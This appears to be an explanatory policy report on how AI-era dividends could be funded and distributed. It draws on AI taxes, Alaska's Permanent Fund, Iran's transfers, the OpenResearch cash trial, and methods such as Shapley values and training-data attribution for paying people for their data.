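Businesses might also avoid the tax by buying from foreign providers, as The AI Daily Brief warns. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes charging it at the point of sale, so a foreign company selling to a customer in Ohio would owe the same as an American one. This would not cover a business that downloads an open-weight model, whose files are free to copy, and runs it on its own computers. Casar's bill would tax that business only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, and the government would again have to prove why the business had cut jobs.

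### Taxing unusually large profits

Korinek and Lockwood also support taxing economic rent, such as monopoly profits or income from a dataset that nobody else can copy. A tax office can do this without knowing how much profit investors needed if it lets companies deduct their investments immediately.

Suppose a company spends $100 on computers that will last a year, and it pays a 21% tax. Deducting the cost saves it $21, so its owners put in $79. If the computers bring in $108, the company pays $22.68 in tax and keeps $85.32, which is an 8% return on $79, the same rate the owners would have earned without the tax. If the computers bring in $200 instead, the government collects $42, twice what it gave up. The government has in effect paid 21% of the cost for 21% of the income, so it gains only if the investment earns more than a normal return.

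Bores's limits on write-offs would undermine this kind of tax. If the company had to wait for its deduction, the tax would also reduce the return on an ordinary investment, and some marginal data centres would no longer be worth building.

A rent tax would raise little while AI companies were losing money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Their profitable suppliers and distributors pay less than the 21% federal rate. The paper cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet and 1.4% for Amazon, from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. They will pay some of that tax later, because faster write-offs only postpone it.

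Other lawmakers would tax the electricity that AI uses. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed charging data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour and expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The table compares what these measures would provide if taxable AI sales were $500 billion and the government shared all the money equally.

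| Measure | Yearly revenue | Per American |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas's electricity tax | $1.76 billion | $5 |
| 3% of AI revenue (Casar's starting rate) | $15 billion | $44 |
| 10% of AI spending (Weinberg) | $50 billion | $146 |
| Ending the five companies' tax breaks | $75 billion | $219 |

In Semafor, Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute estimates that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of today's federal budget. Weinberg's tax and the $75 billion together would cover about 3% of that. Bourne thinks it is too early to debate such a payment. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, also oppose an "apocalypse clause" in the tax code.

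Korinek and Lockwood have also been accused, in a self-published rebuttal by djarid, of protecting AI capital from all taxation in the near term. That overstates their position, since they would tax rents through the corporate tax. But a consumption tax collects nothing from a shareholder who reinvests every dollar, while a laid-off worker living on savings pays it on nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with spending. The worker would then pay a lower rate than a rich person who spent freely, but the shareholder could still defer the tax for as long as the money stayed invested.

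*Public Finance in the Age of AI* accepts that even a tax on consumption could fail if AI systems one day ran companies by themselves and reinvested nearly everything they earned, because human consumption would then be a small part of the economy. The paper treats taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. If AI capital worth $100 billion grew by 10% a year, people could take $10 billion every year without shrinking it. If they took nothing for ten years, the capital would grow to $259 billion and they could then take $26 billion a year. The right tax rate therefore depends on how willing people are to wait.

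### Anthropic's tax options

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sets out policy options for different degrees of disruption. For moderate disruption, they include taxes on computing power or token generation to offset job losses, according to Eastgate Software's *Anthropic outlines policies to manage AI's economic impact*. For rapid change, the options include public wealth funds, new taxes on business wealth and income, and a value-added tax (VAT), which applies to general consumer spending and refunds the tax businesses pay on their inputs. Anthropic did not endorse any of these options. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid taxes such as the one on computing power at this stage.

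A VAT would raise more than a tax on AI because it covers much more of the economy. American households spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so a 1% tax on half of that would raise $105 billion, or $307 per person. But households would bear most of the tax. Someone who spent $30,700 a year on taxed goods would pay $307 and get $307 back, so people who spent less would gain.

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a universal basic income. He did not set a rate or define the companies. If the tax were on profits, Anthropic would owe nothing until it made a profit. A capital gains tax has a similar delay, because investors pay it only when they sell. If the rate rose by ten percentage points, a founder who sold shares at a $10 billion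 gain would owe an extra $1 billion, while one who kept the shares would owe nothing.

Before that point, Amodei would try to slow job losses with tax incentives for employers that keep their staff and with wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. He accepts that these policies would make markets less efficient and expects AI's productivity gains to cover the cost. If he is right about those gains, the case against taxing business inputs also gets weaker, because a fast-growing economy can absorb some inefficiency.

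### South Korea's surplus

South Korea's chip boom gives it the kind of money that American plans hope to raise, without a new tax on AI. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, suggested sharing the surplus as a "national dividend". The country's main share index fell by as much as 5.1% amid fears of a new levy on company profits, though other factors may have contributed. Kim clarified that he meant surplus revenue from existing taxes, which mattered to investors because sharing it would cost them nothing extra. Workers at Samsung and SK Hynix were also seeking part of the same profits through bonuses.

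In July the government turned to the investment fund that Yi reported. The K-Bonus would instead spend some of the surplus now, giving about 52 million people 150,000 won each at a total cost of 7.8 trillion won. If the fund invested that money and paid out 4% a year, each person would get only 6,000 won (less than $5) annually, but the payments could continue after the boom. Chip profits have risen and fallen sharply in the past, so a government that promised 150,000 won every year might have to borrow to pay it in the next slump. By early December the government had not paid either kind of dividend.

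## What happens when governments pay everyone a dividend?

Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, and in 2011 Iran began making monthly payments to more than 70 million people. Researchers have found no large fall in employment in either place, though a bigger payment in an American trial led people to work somewhat less. The dividends have not been dependable. After inflation, Alaska's 2025 payment was the smallest in its history.

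### How Alaska turns oil into cheques

In the 1970s, oil from Alaska's North Slope brought the state a windfall of nearly $900 million, and legislators quickly spent it. Voters then created the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and invests them around the world. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reports that yearly oil revenue fell from 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016. The fund's income now comes almost entirely from investments, so it no longer rises and falls with Alaska's economy.

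State law sets aside 10.5% of the fund's total income over five years for dividends, which is about half of an average year's income. If the fund earned $15 billion over five years, the dividends would total $1.58 billion, or $2,500 for each of 630,000 people. If a year with no income then replaced a $2 billion year in the five-year total, the dividend would fall only to about $2,170.

Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a year can usually apply, including children and permanent residents who are not citizens. Between 1982 and 2015, the regular dividend ranged from $331 (in 1984) to $2,072 (in 2015). The average family received about $3,900 a year.

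### Did Alaskans stop working?

Every Alaskan gets the dividend, so researchers can't compare Alaskans who received it with those who didn't. Jones and Marinescu instead built a "synthetic Alaska" by weighting other states so that their average resembled Alaska in employment, age, education and industry before 1982. For employment, they used Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They compared the real and synthetic Alaskas from 1982 to 2014.

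The share of people with jobs was only 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska. The share working part-time, which was about 10% before the dividend, was 1.8 points higher, and the increase was largest among married women. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, and some people who would otherwise have stayed at home may have taken part-time jobs, but the data can't separate these two effects.

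This study's margin of error runs from a 3.0-point fall in employment to a 3.3-point rise, so it does not prove that a dividend has no effect on employment, although people often read it that way. Jones and Marinescu calculate from earlier research on lottery winners that the extra income alone should have lowered employment by 1.7 points. They estimate that spending the dividend in local shops and restaurants should have raised it by 1.0, for a net fall of 0.7. All of these figures fit within the margin of error, but the study does make a collapse in employment very unlikely. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, which may have encouraged people to work and hidden some of the dividend's effect.

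### $1,000 a month for three years

The best American evidence on larger payments comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab that Sam Altman founded, according to The 19th (2024). It enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household income averaged about $29,900. It chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month, with no conditions, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as the control group.

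*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combined surveys with employers' reports to state agencies. According to figures revised in January 2026, the payments reduced the share of recipients with a job by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients' yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 lower than the control group's. For every extra dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less.

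Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs or start noticeably more businesses, and they were no happier than the control group after the first year. But their household income in the third year, including the payments, averaged $57,710, compared with $51,570 in the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

OpenResearch reports that recipients' spending rose by $310 a month, including $67 more on food, $52 on rent and $50 on transport. Recipients also gave more help to other people. The extra spending and roughly $270 a month in lost household earnings account for only about $580 of the $950 difference between the two groups' payments. Vivalt and colleagues found little sign that recipients saved the rest, so the surveys probably missed some spending.

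Later papers cover the payments' effects on the rest of the household. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that other household members together earned about $1,700 less a year but were more likely to take part in education or training. The payments had no overall effect on whether households stayed together. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, parents who received the money reported spending more on their children and supervising them more closely.

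After the payments ended, the gap in employment shrank and was no longer statistically significant. That suggests most people who left work could return, but the estimates are imprecise. In *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues plan to analyse what happened to participants up to March 2026, which should give a fuller answer.

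### Why other pilots seem to disagree

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) is a review for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. It counted 122 American pilots since 2017, of which 30 were randomised trials that reported employment. On average, payments in those 30 trials raised employment by 0.8 percentage points. In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, however, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

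The larger trials deserve more weight because half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer, and in a trial that small, a few people finding or losing work could change the result. Trials that reported dropouts lost an average of 37% of their participants, which could skew the results if people who had found steady jobs were more or less willing than others to keep answering surveys.

The Economic Security Project's *What happens to work when people receive a guaranteed income?* (2026) concludes, more hopefully, that cash strengthens employment. The group campaigns for such payments and has funded some of the pilots. Its review includes changes in participants' work over the course of a pilot, which can mislead when the economy is recovering. In the OpenResearch trial, employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients, but it rose slightly more in the control group, from 59% to 74%.

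### Iran paid far more people

Iran's payments began as compensation for the sudden removal of energy subsidies. *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) put them at 28% of the median household income per person. The study compared households for which the payment was a large addition to income with those for which it was small, and also used differences in when families began to receive the money. It found no evidence that people worked less overall, and women and self-employed men seem to have worked more. An earlier version of the paper made an exception for young people with weak ties to the job market, and suggested that some service workers had used the cash to expand their businesses.

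This is encouraging evidence about large payments, but many families were much less than 28% better off. If a household received $100 but paid $60 more for fuel and other goods, it gained only $40, so it had little reason to give up a job. In an article for the IGC, a research centre that studies economic growth, the two economists argue that paying for the transfers with higher energy prices, rather than an income tax, also avoided discouraging people from working.

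### What carries over to an AI dividend

Alaska's dividend is a good guide to the effects of paying each person about $1,000 a year, the most the Sanders bill could plausibly pay at first. If people respond to small payments in the same proportion as in the OpenResearch trial, a family of four that received $4,000 would earn about $1,100 less. The $44 per person from Casar's starting tax rate would hardly affect anyone's decision to work. The trial is more relevant to an income of $1,000 a month, which AI taxes and public shareholdings could not come close to funding in 2026.

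A three-year payment can understate or overstate how much a permanent one would reduce work. Some recipients may have kept jobs they disliked because they knew the money would stop. Others may have taken time off while they could afford it, planning to return later. Alaska's dividend has lasted long enough for people to plan around it, but it is too small to show how they would respond to a permanent $12,000 a year.

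Alaska's fund earns most of its income from investments elsewhere, so its dividend brings new spending into the state. A national AI dividend in the US would largely move money from one group of Americans to another. It would still increase spending if the recipients spent more of each dollar than the shareholders or customers who paid for it. Where homes are scarce, though, some of the money would go to landlords as higher rents. A trial with 1,000 recipients spread across 19 counties is too small to measure this.

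The biggest difference between OpenResearch's trial and an AI dividend may be the job market. OpenResearch ran its trial while employers were hiring quickly after the pandemic. A recipient who left a warehouse job could leave the employer short of staff, but could expect to find another job later. If AI has removed half the warehouse jobs, someone else will gladly take the vacancy, so the economy loses less when a recipient stops working. But that recipient will find it much harder to return to work. A dividend might also help workers hold out for better pay, although wages did not noticeably rise in the trial.

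### How Alaska's formula lost its force

Alaska has no state income or sales tax, and it relied on oil to pay for most public services. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, the state ran large deficits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which fell to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year. Alaska's constitution prevents politicians from spending the fund's principal, but the court ruled that dividends needed a yearly appropriation, whatever the formula required.

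Since 2017, Alaska's legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024). It chose $1,100 in 2017 (Hughes, *PFD amount announced*, 2017) and $1,000 in 2025, the smallest dividend ever after inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900 for 2025, roughly what the formula would have paid. The latest payment, in October 2026, was $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

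Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) puts the fund's value at $83 billion and reports that it pays for 50% to 60% of state operations. The $1,000 dividend cost $685 million. A $3,900 dividend would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the state's education and health departments combined. Since 2020, lawmakers have nevertheless approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

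Cutting the dividend to balance a budget falls hardest on poorer families. A cut of $1,000 a person takes $4,000 from a family of four, which is 10% of income for a family earning $40,000 and 1% for one earning $400,000. An income tax could raise the same money mostly from people who could better afford it. But voters who pay no income tax are reluctant to start, and cutting the dividend doesn't require anyone to file a tax return.

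### Norway spends the money through its budget

Norway puts the state's oil and gas income into a fund worth more than £1.5 trillion, which invests only abroad. The government uses some of the money to cover the gap between its spending and its other revenue. Under a guideline that most parties accept, the government should take out an average of about 3% of the fund's value a year, which is the return it expects after inflation, but it can spend more in a recession and less in a boom.

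Three per cent of £1.5 trillion is £45 billion, or about £8,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Norwegians receive that benefit as hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes than they would otherwise pay. They don't get cheques, so politicians have no separate payment to cut.

Norway's rule has lasted without much legal protection, even though Alaska's formula failed despite being written into law. Norway kept its high taxes on income and spending, so it did not need to take everything the fund earned. An AI dividend would be safer in a country whose ordinary taxes already cover most of its public services. But if AI reduced the tax revenue from wages, the government would come under the same pressure as Alaska.

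### Rules for a fund that can lose half its value

An AI fund would be much riskier than Alaska's or Norway's, at least until it bought other investments. The table shows the yearly payment per American under three rules if Sanders's fund started at $7 trillion, fell to $3.5 trillion in the first year and stayed there.

| | 5% of current value | 5% of five-year average | 3% of five-year average |
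|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $1,020 | $1,020 | $610 |
| First year | $510 | $920 | $550 |
| Third year | $510 | $720 | $430 |
| Fifth year | $510 | $510 | $310 |

Averaging gives households time to adjust, but in the first year a 5% payout would take 9% of what was left in the fund. If the fund had to sell shares to pay it, less would remain to benefit from a recovery. A 3% payout is safer, but the first cheque would be much smaller. Averaging also delayed the effect of the 2008 financial crisis on Alaska's regular dividend, which was $2,069 that year and reached its low of $878 in 2012.

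The payment also has to keep up with prices. Iran set its transfer in rials and left the amount unchanged for years, so inflation reduced its value without any vote. At 20% inflation, a fixed payment loses half its value in about four years. Paying a percentage of a fund avoids this if the fund's investments grow at least as fast as prices.

Protecting the principal is not enough if politicians can spend all the income on something else. The Sanders bill has this weakness, since Congress would decide each year whether to release any money. A constitutional rule could guarantee residents a share of the payout, or the law could make them beneficiaries of a trust, with the right to sue. Either measure would probably have prevented Alaska's dividend cuts, but the state would have had to raise taxes or cut services instead. A rule that forces a government to close schools while it sends cheques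 to millionaires may not last. A sensible compromise would guarantee a modest minimum and let lawmakers decide the rest.

### Cash, services or accounts

Cash is most useful when people need different things. In the OpenResearch trial, one recipient left work to teach her children at home, and another used the money to take a lower-paid job that led to two promotions. One government service could not easily have met both needs. A dividend also reaches people whom public services treat badly or fail to find.

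A dividend is a poor way to pay for rare, expensive needs. Suppose one person in a hundred needs a $100,000 operation. If everyone contributes $1,000 to a public health service, it can pay for all the operations. If the same money is sent out as $1,000 cheques, each patient can pay for only 1% of an operation. A dividend is also a poor way to pay for things people use together, such as roads and clean air. For someone who is healthy and already has good schools nearby, the cheque may be worth more than extra spending on public services.

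Accounts suit people who want wealth rather than a little more income. If a government put $1,000 a year into a child's account for 18 years and it earned 5%, the account would hold about $28,000, enough to help with a degree or a deposit on a home. Most families would not save that much from a yearly cheque, judging by how little people saved in the trial. But the money would not help a parent who lost a job when the child was six, and a market crash just before the child turned 18 could halve it.

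Individual accounts protect people's money from politicians better than annual dividends do. In 2005 Britain launched Child Trust Funds, which gave each child a voucher, usually for £250, to invest until the age of 18. A new government ended the scheme for children born from 2011, but those who already had accounts kept them. Alaskans had no such claim to the dividend money they expected in 2016. Accounts therefore make sense for a windfall that may not last, such as South Korea's chip revenue. But a worker displaced this year needs cash, and probably much more of it than an equal dividend would provide.

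## How much is one person's data worth to an AI company?

One person's data is usually worth very little to a company that already holds data from millions of other people. Estimates of tens of dollars a year mostly come from dividing a company's revenue by its number of users. Gregory Barber, an editor at Wired, earned 0.3 cents from selling his location, health and Facebook data, according to American Action Forum's *A Dive Into Digital Dividends*. A South Korean province, the first government to pay a data dividend, put about 10 US cents on each eligible payment card.

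### Three plans and one payment

When Governor Newsom called for a data dividend in 2019, he told Californians that "your data has value and it belongs to you" and asked his staff to develop a proposal. He didn't say how the state would set the price. Vincent and Hecht (2023), in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, point out that such a promise could mean working out what each person's data is worth or estimating what all Californians' data is worth together.

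Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, sought payments for individuals. His Data Dividend Project, launched in 2020, offered to act as people's agent and use California's privacy law to win them money from technology companies. Yang hoped that tens of thousands of Americans would soon receive $20, $50 or $100 through a payment app. Vice's *Andrew Yang’s Data Dividend Isn’t Radical, It’s Useless* calculates that paying a million people $100 each would cost $100 million, about 0.06% of Alphabet's 2019 revenue. A $5 billion fine for mishandling data had already caused Facebook little trouble. The article also objects to the sale of privacy and argues that a dividend from companies' overall profits would do more for people.

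The California Data Dividends Working Group (2020), formed by scholars and practitioners after Newsom's speech, wanted to pay Californians as a group. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and RadicalxChange, which promotes new economic and democratic institutions, both published its plan. The Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works* argues that AI learns from the pooled records of many people, so a dividend should treat those records as "our data".

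Under the plan, California would tax companies according to how much their business depends on collecting and storing user data, and tax sales of personal data. The money would go to public goods such as education, public wifi and savings accounts for everyone. A new Data Relations Board would study the data economy and could support cooperatives that negotiate with companies for their members. Companies could reduce their tax by contributing useful non-personal data to a public trust. If the tax raised $1 billion a year, that would be about $25 for each of California's roughly 40 million residents.

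Between 20 and 22 February 2020, Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, credited 120 won to each of 360,782 local currency cards, which people use to pay at shops in their own area (Gyeonggi Province, 2020). The total was 43.3 million won, or about $36,000. The money came from selling records of card transactions, with names and other identifying details removed, to universities, research institutes and companies.

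Gyeonggi-do's *The virtuous circle of data value* (2020) calculates the payment as the income from data sales, minus the cost of processing the data, divided by the number of cards. The province paid the same amount for every card used in a participating area between April and December 2019, so someone who had bought one coffee got as much as someone who shopped every day, and a person with two active cards was paid twice. The province described the payment as a one-off pilot, and the governor, Lee Jae-myung, now South Korea's president, hoped that private companies would follow. But even if the income after costs had been ten times higher, the payment would have been only about a dollar per card.

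### Why revenue per user is too high

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had revenue of $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an average of 3.64 billion daily users, as Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. That is $17.75 per user for the quarter. But Meta's costs were $51.6 billion, or $14.18 per user, which left $3.57 per user.

Those costs included a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Without it, Meta would have kept $6.29 per user, or $2.72 more. The settlement didn't change how useful anyone's data was, so profit per user is a poor measure of what data is worth. For 2025, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion and an operating profit of $83 billion, or about $56 and $23 per daily user.

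Even the $23 overstates what one person's data is worth, because part of it has to reward the investors who paid for the data centres and software. Much of it also comes from users' attention rather than their data. Advertisers pay television stations for viewers' attention, even though the stations know little about individual viewers. If one person left Instagram, Meta could no longer show them ads there, but its system for choosing ads would work just as well for everyone else.

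Data can also be valuable to one company and nearly worthless to another. When part of the casino company Caesars went bankrupt, its customer loyalty programme was valued at almost $1 billion, more than any of its other assets. The American Action Forum notes that the programme would still have been hard to sell, because a buyer would have struggled to combine it with its own. Businesses that tried to trade in personal data have mostly failed. AllAdvantage, which paid people to browse the web in the 1990s, spent millions of dollars and then had to auction its assets.

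The American Action Forum also argues that users already get something valuable in return. In one study it cites, people wanted more than $1,000 to give up Facebook for a year. Vincent and Hecht reply that a dividend could account for free services, but that the public might still not consider them a fair exchange. The Forum's argument is weaker for companies that sell AI models, since a novelist whose books helped train a chatbot may never use it. For the same reason, dividing an AI company's revenue by its number of subscribers is a poor way to estimate what it owes the people who wrote its training data.

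### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

A better method is to measure how much worse an AI model would be without a person's data. In leave-one-out, a developer trains a model on everyone's data, trains it again without one person's, and pays that person the difference in value. If *v* is the value of a model trained on a given set of data, the payment is *v*(everyone) − *v*(everyone except that person).

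Suppose three farmers, Ana, Ben and Cal, photograph a crop disease. One farmer's photos are too few to train a useful model, so they are worth nothing alone. Any two farmers' photos are enough to train a model worth $90, and the third farmer's photos don't improve it. If Ana withdraws, the company still has a $90 model, so she is paid nothing under leave-one-out. The same is true of Ben and Cal, so all three get nothing, although the company would have no product without at least two of them.

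The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this problem. If the contributors join one at a time, each person's Shapley value is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cal | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| Ana, Cal, Ben | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| Ben, Ana, Cal | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| Ben, Cal, Ana | $0 | $0 | $90 |
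| Cal, Ana, Ben | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| Cal, Ben, Ana | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| Average | $30 | $30 | $30 |

The farmer who joins second makes the model possible and gets credit for the full $90. Each farmer is second in two of the six orders, so each receives $30, and the payments add up to the model's value. Leave-one-out payments can add up to a different amount. If the model had required all three farmers' photos, removing any one farmer's would have made it impossible, and the company would have owed each farmer $90, or $270 in total.

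Shapley payments depend on how people group themselves. If Ana and Ben offer their photos only as a package, the package is worth $90 with or without Cal. Both methods then give the pair $90 and Cal nothing, though nobody's photos have changed. This is the basic argument for a data coalition, an organisation that bargains over data on behalf of many people.

A data owner can also earn more by splitting up its collection. Suppose two photo agencies each have enough pictures to train the $90 model alone. The Shapley value gives them $45 each. If the first agency divides its pictures between two companies it owns, and each half is still enough to train the model, the three equal contributors get $30 each. The agency now collects $60 for the same pictures. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this a "shell company attack" and proposes a formula that values the items in each group individually,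 so owners gain nothing by regrouping them.

Both methods require a lot of computation to get an exact answer. Leave-one-out requires retraining the model once for each contributor, and the Shapley value requires a model for every possible combination of contributors. For ten contributors that is 1,024 models, and for 30 it is more than a billion. Researchers therefore use approximations. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), for example, trains a second model to predict the Shapley values, which avoids repeating the whole calculation for each new test.

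### How unequal would the payments be?

Vincent and Hecht simulated data dividends to see how much the choice of method matters. They mainly used artificial data in which each record stood for one person's contribution, and trained simple models to sort the records into categories. Each experiment used 5,000 records in batches of 200. They found similar patterns in Covertype, a real forest dataset of about 580,000 records.

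Researchers valued each record with Beta Shapley, a version of the Shapley value that can give more weight to what a record adds to a small dataset or to a large one. When the weighting emphasised what a record added to about 25 others, the most useful record improved the model's accuracy by 7.34 percentage points. When it emphasised what a record added to about 175 others, the best record added only 0.7 points, because a model that has already seen many examples learns less from one more. For one person's data in a pool of a billion people, the figure would be close to zero.

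Some records made the model worse, so the designers of a dividend would also have to decide how to treat negative scores. The table divides $8,000 (an average of $2,000 each) among four people whose data changes a model's accuracy by 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 points. It uses three rules that Vincent and Hecht tested. "Shift" raises every score by the same amount so that the lowest is zero, "clip" counts negative scores as zero, and the third rule pays the same amount to everyone with a positive score.

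| Effect on accuracy | Shift | Clip | Equal pay for positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | $4,000 | $5,333 | $4,000 |
| +0.1 | $3,000 | $2,667 | $4,000 |
| −0.1 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| −0.2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the simulations, shifting generally produced the most equal payments and clipping the least equal. Payments were also more unequal when the method emphasised what a record added to a large group. The scores were closer together in that case, but more of them were negative, and each payment depends on how a score compares with the others.

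Vincent and Hecht then imagined sending American households an average of $2,000 each. If the most useful data came from poor households, some of the unequal schemes would reduce income inequality about as much as giving $4,000 to every household in the poorer half, but the same schemes would increase inequality if that data came from rich households. They think the second case is more likely, because computer systems often work less well for disadvantaged groups.

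*Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of “Data Dividends”* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulated payments for data using ten datasets, including medical records, product reviews and pictures of clothes. It measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same and 100 if one person gets everything. Some payment rules produced scores of around 80, compared with 39.1 for American incomes. In a dataset about people's incomes, a few contributors earned 25 to 50 times the average payment, and under one rule the typical man received 2.5 times as much as the typical woman.

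These studies can't predict what a real dividend would pay, since they use small models and invented budgets, but they are good evidence that technical choices can determine who gets the money. The test used to score the model can also determine this. Testing a chatbot on English contract law would give most of the credit to legal writing in English, while testing it on Welsh conversation would reward Welsh speakers.

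### Tracing an answer to its training data

An AI company could instead pay people whenever their work influences one of its model's answers. Identifying those influences is known as training data attribution. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "fundamental open problem".

The usual approach is to estimate how a model's answer would change if a training example counted slightly more or less. During training, each example pushes the model's internal settings in a particular direction, called its gradient, and the example gets credit if that direction makes the answer more likely. Berdoz and colleagues instead start with an answer the model has written. They adjust the model a little towards that answer, and a little away from it, then check which training examples the model has become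 better or worse at predicting. This method did better than earlier ones on their measures of influence.

Researchers can test an estimate by changing the training data, retraining the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Vincent and colleagues did this in 2019 by removing examples one at a time. The correlation between predicted and actual effects (1 is a perfect match) was 0.93 for their simplest type of model but only 0.24 for a neural network, the type of system behind today's AI. For the network's 50 most influential examples, it was 0.79. An estimate may therefore be good enough to identify a few important sources but almost useless for deciding what to pay everyone else.

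Retraining a leading language model to check estimates of how its training data affects it would be extremely expensive. *dattri-LLM* (2026) checked its estimates by retraining models with up to 7 billion adjustable settings, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Its estimates were more accurate when it kept more information about each example, but took much longer to compute.

Even preparing to trace answers can be expensive. According to *Traceprop* (2026), the usual methods go through the training data once or twice more after training, which often costs more than fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model. If one pass costs $10,000, this could add $10,000 to $20,000 before the company traces any answers. *Traceprop* avoids the extra passes by saving the necessary information during training, but that doesn't help with models that have already been trained.

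A method that takes less computation is to search the training data for passages that resemble the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this method and calls the result a proxy for influence, which doesn't prove that a passage caused the answer. If a chatbot explains photosynthesis, the closest match might be one textbook, even though the model would have given the same answer after training on any of a thousand others.

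Modern models are also trained in several stages and may learn first from web pages, then from sample conversations, then by practising tasks. *DebugLM* (2026) warns that tracing becomes unstable when the data and goals change between stages. *Content ARCs* (2025) says that tracing causes across billions of training items is an open problem for royalties.

Better accuracy might not be enough, because AI companies would have a reason to manipulate the results. *FU-AUTHOR* (2026) shows that a company can reduce the credit authors receive by giving a model extra training on their work or making it partly forget copyright-free material. The company still benefits from their writing but owes them less. It doesn't have to break the rules of the payment scheme, and an independent auditor could check the calculations and find nothing wrong. The attack worked against TRAK and LoGra, two methods that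 researchers have proposed for paying authors.

For music, *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) suggests choosing each creator's type of contract based on how accurately a company can trace that creator's work. This is sensible because a royalty based on poor tracing would depend partly on luck, and a flat fee might then be fairer. Either way, most people would receive tiny sums. If an AI company earned one cent from an answer, paid out 10% and divided the money among 1,000 sources, each source would need to contribute to a million answers to earn a dollar.

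Paying for data in advance would avoid the need for tracing, but *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues that only the richest companies could afford to do this at scale. At one cent a word, the data for a model trained on 10 trillion words would cost $100 billion. The paper suggests royalties as an alternative, but companies would then still have to work out how to divide them.

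### The case for paying everyone the same

If nobody can measure individual contributions reliably, equal payments avoid spending money on estimates that only look precise. They are easy to calculate, and a company can't reduce them by changing its training methods. They may even be roughly accurate. Vincent and Hecht cite a mathematical result that dividing the value equally approximates the Shapley value fairly well for learning methods whose output barely changes when one example is removed. Ana, Ben and Cal got equal payments because their photos were interchangeable, and most people's everyday posts may be nearly interchangeable in a pool of billions.

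That argument supports equal pay for similar contributions. It doesn't cover a doctor who wrote up the only known cases of a rare disease, or someone who contributed nothing. *AME* (2026) makes a related objection to sharing money according to how much data each person supplies. That method is easy to use but ignores differences in the data's value.

A harder objection is that an equal payment to all residents is no longer payment for data. Vincent and Hecht point out that if California taxed AI companies and shared the money equally among its residents, it would in effect value every Californian's data equally and everyone else's at zero. Even a newborn who had contributed no data would qualify. The payment would then be an ordinary AI dividend, and its supporters would need another reason for it, such as public ownership or insurance.

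The working group could answer that data still determines which companies pay, since its tax would rise with a company's dependence on user data. That is a reasonable basis for a tax, but it gives no way to decide how large the tax should be. Gyeonggi tied its dividend more closely to data by paying only card users, with money from the sale of their own records, and the payment was 120 won.

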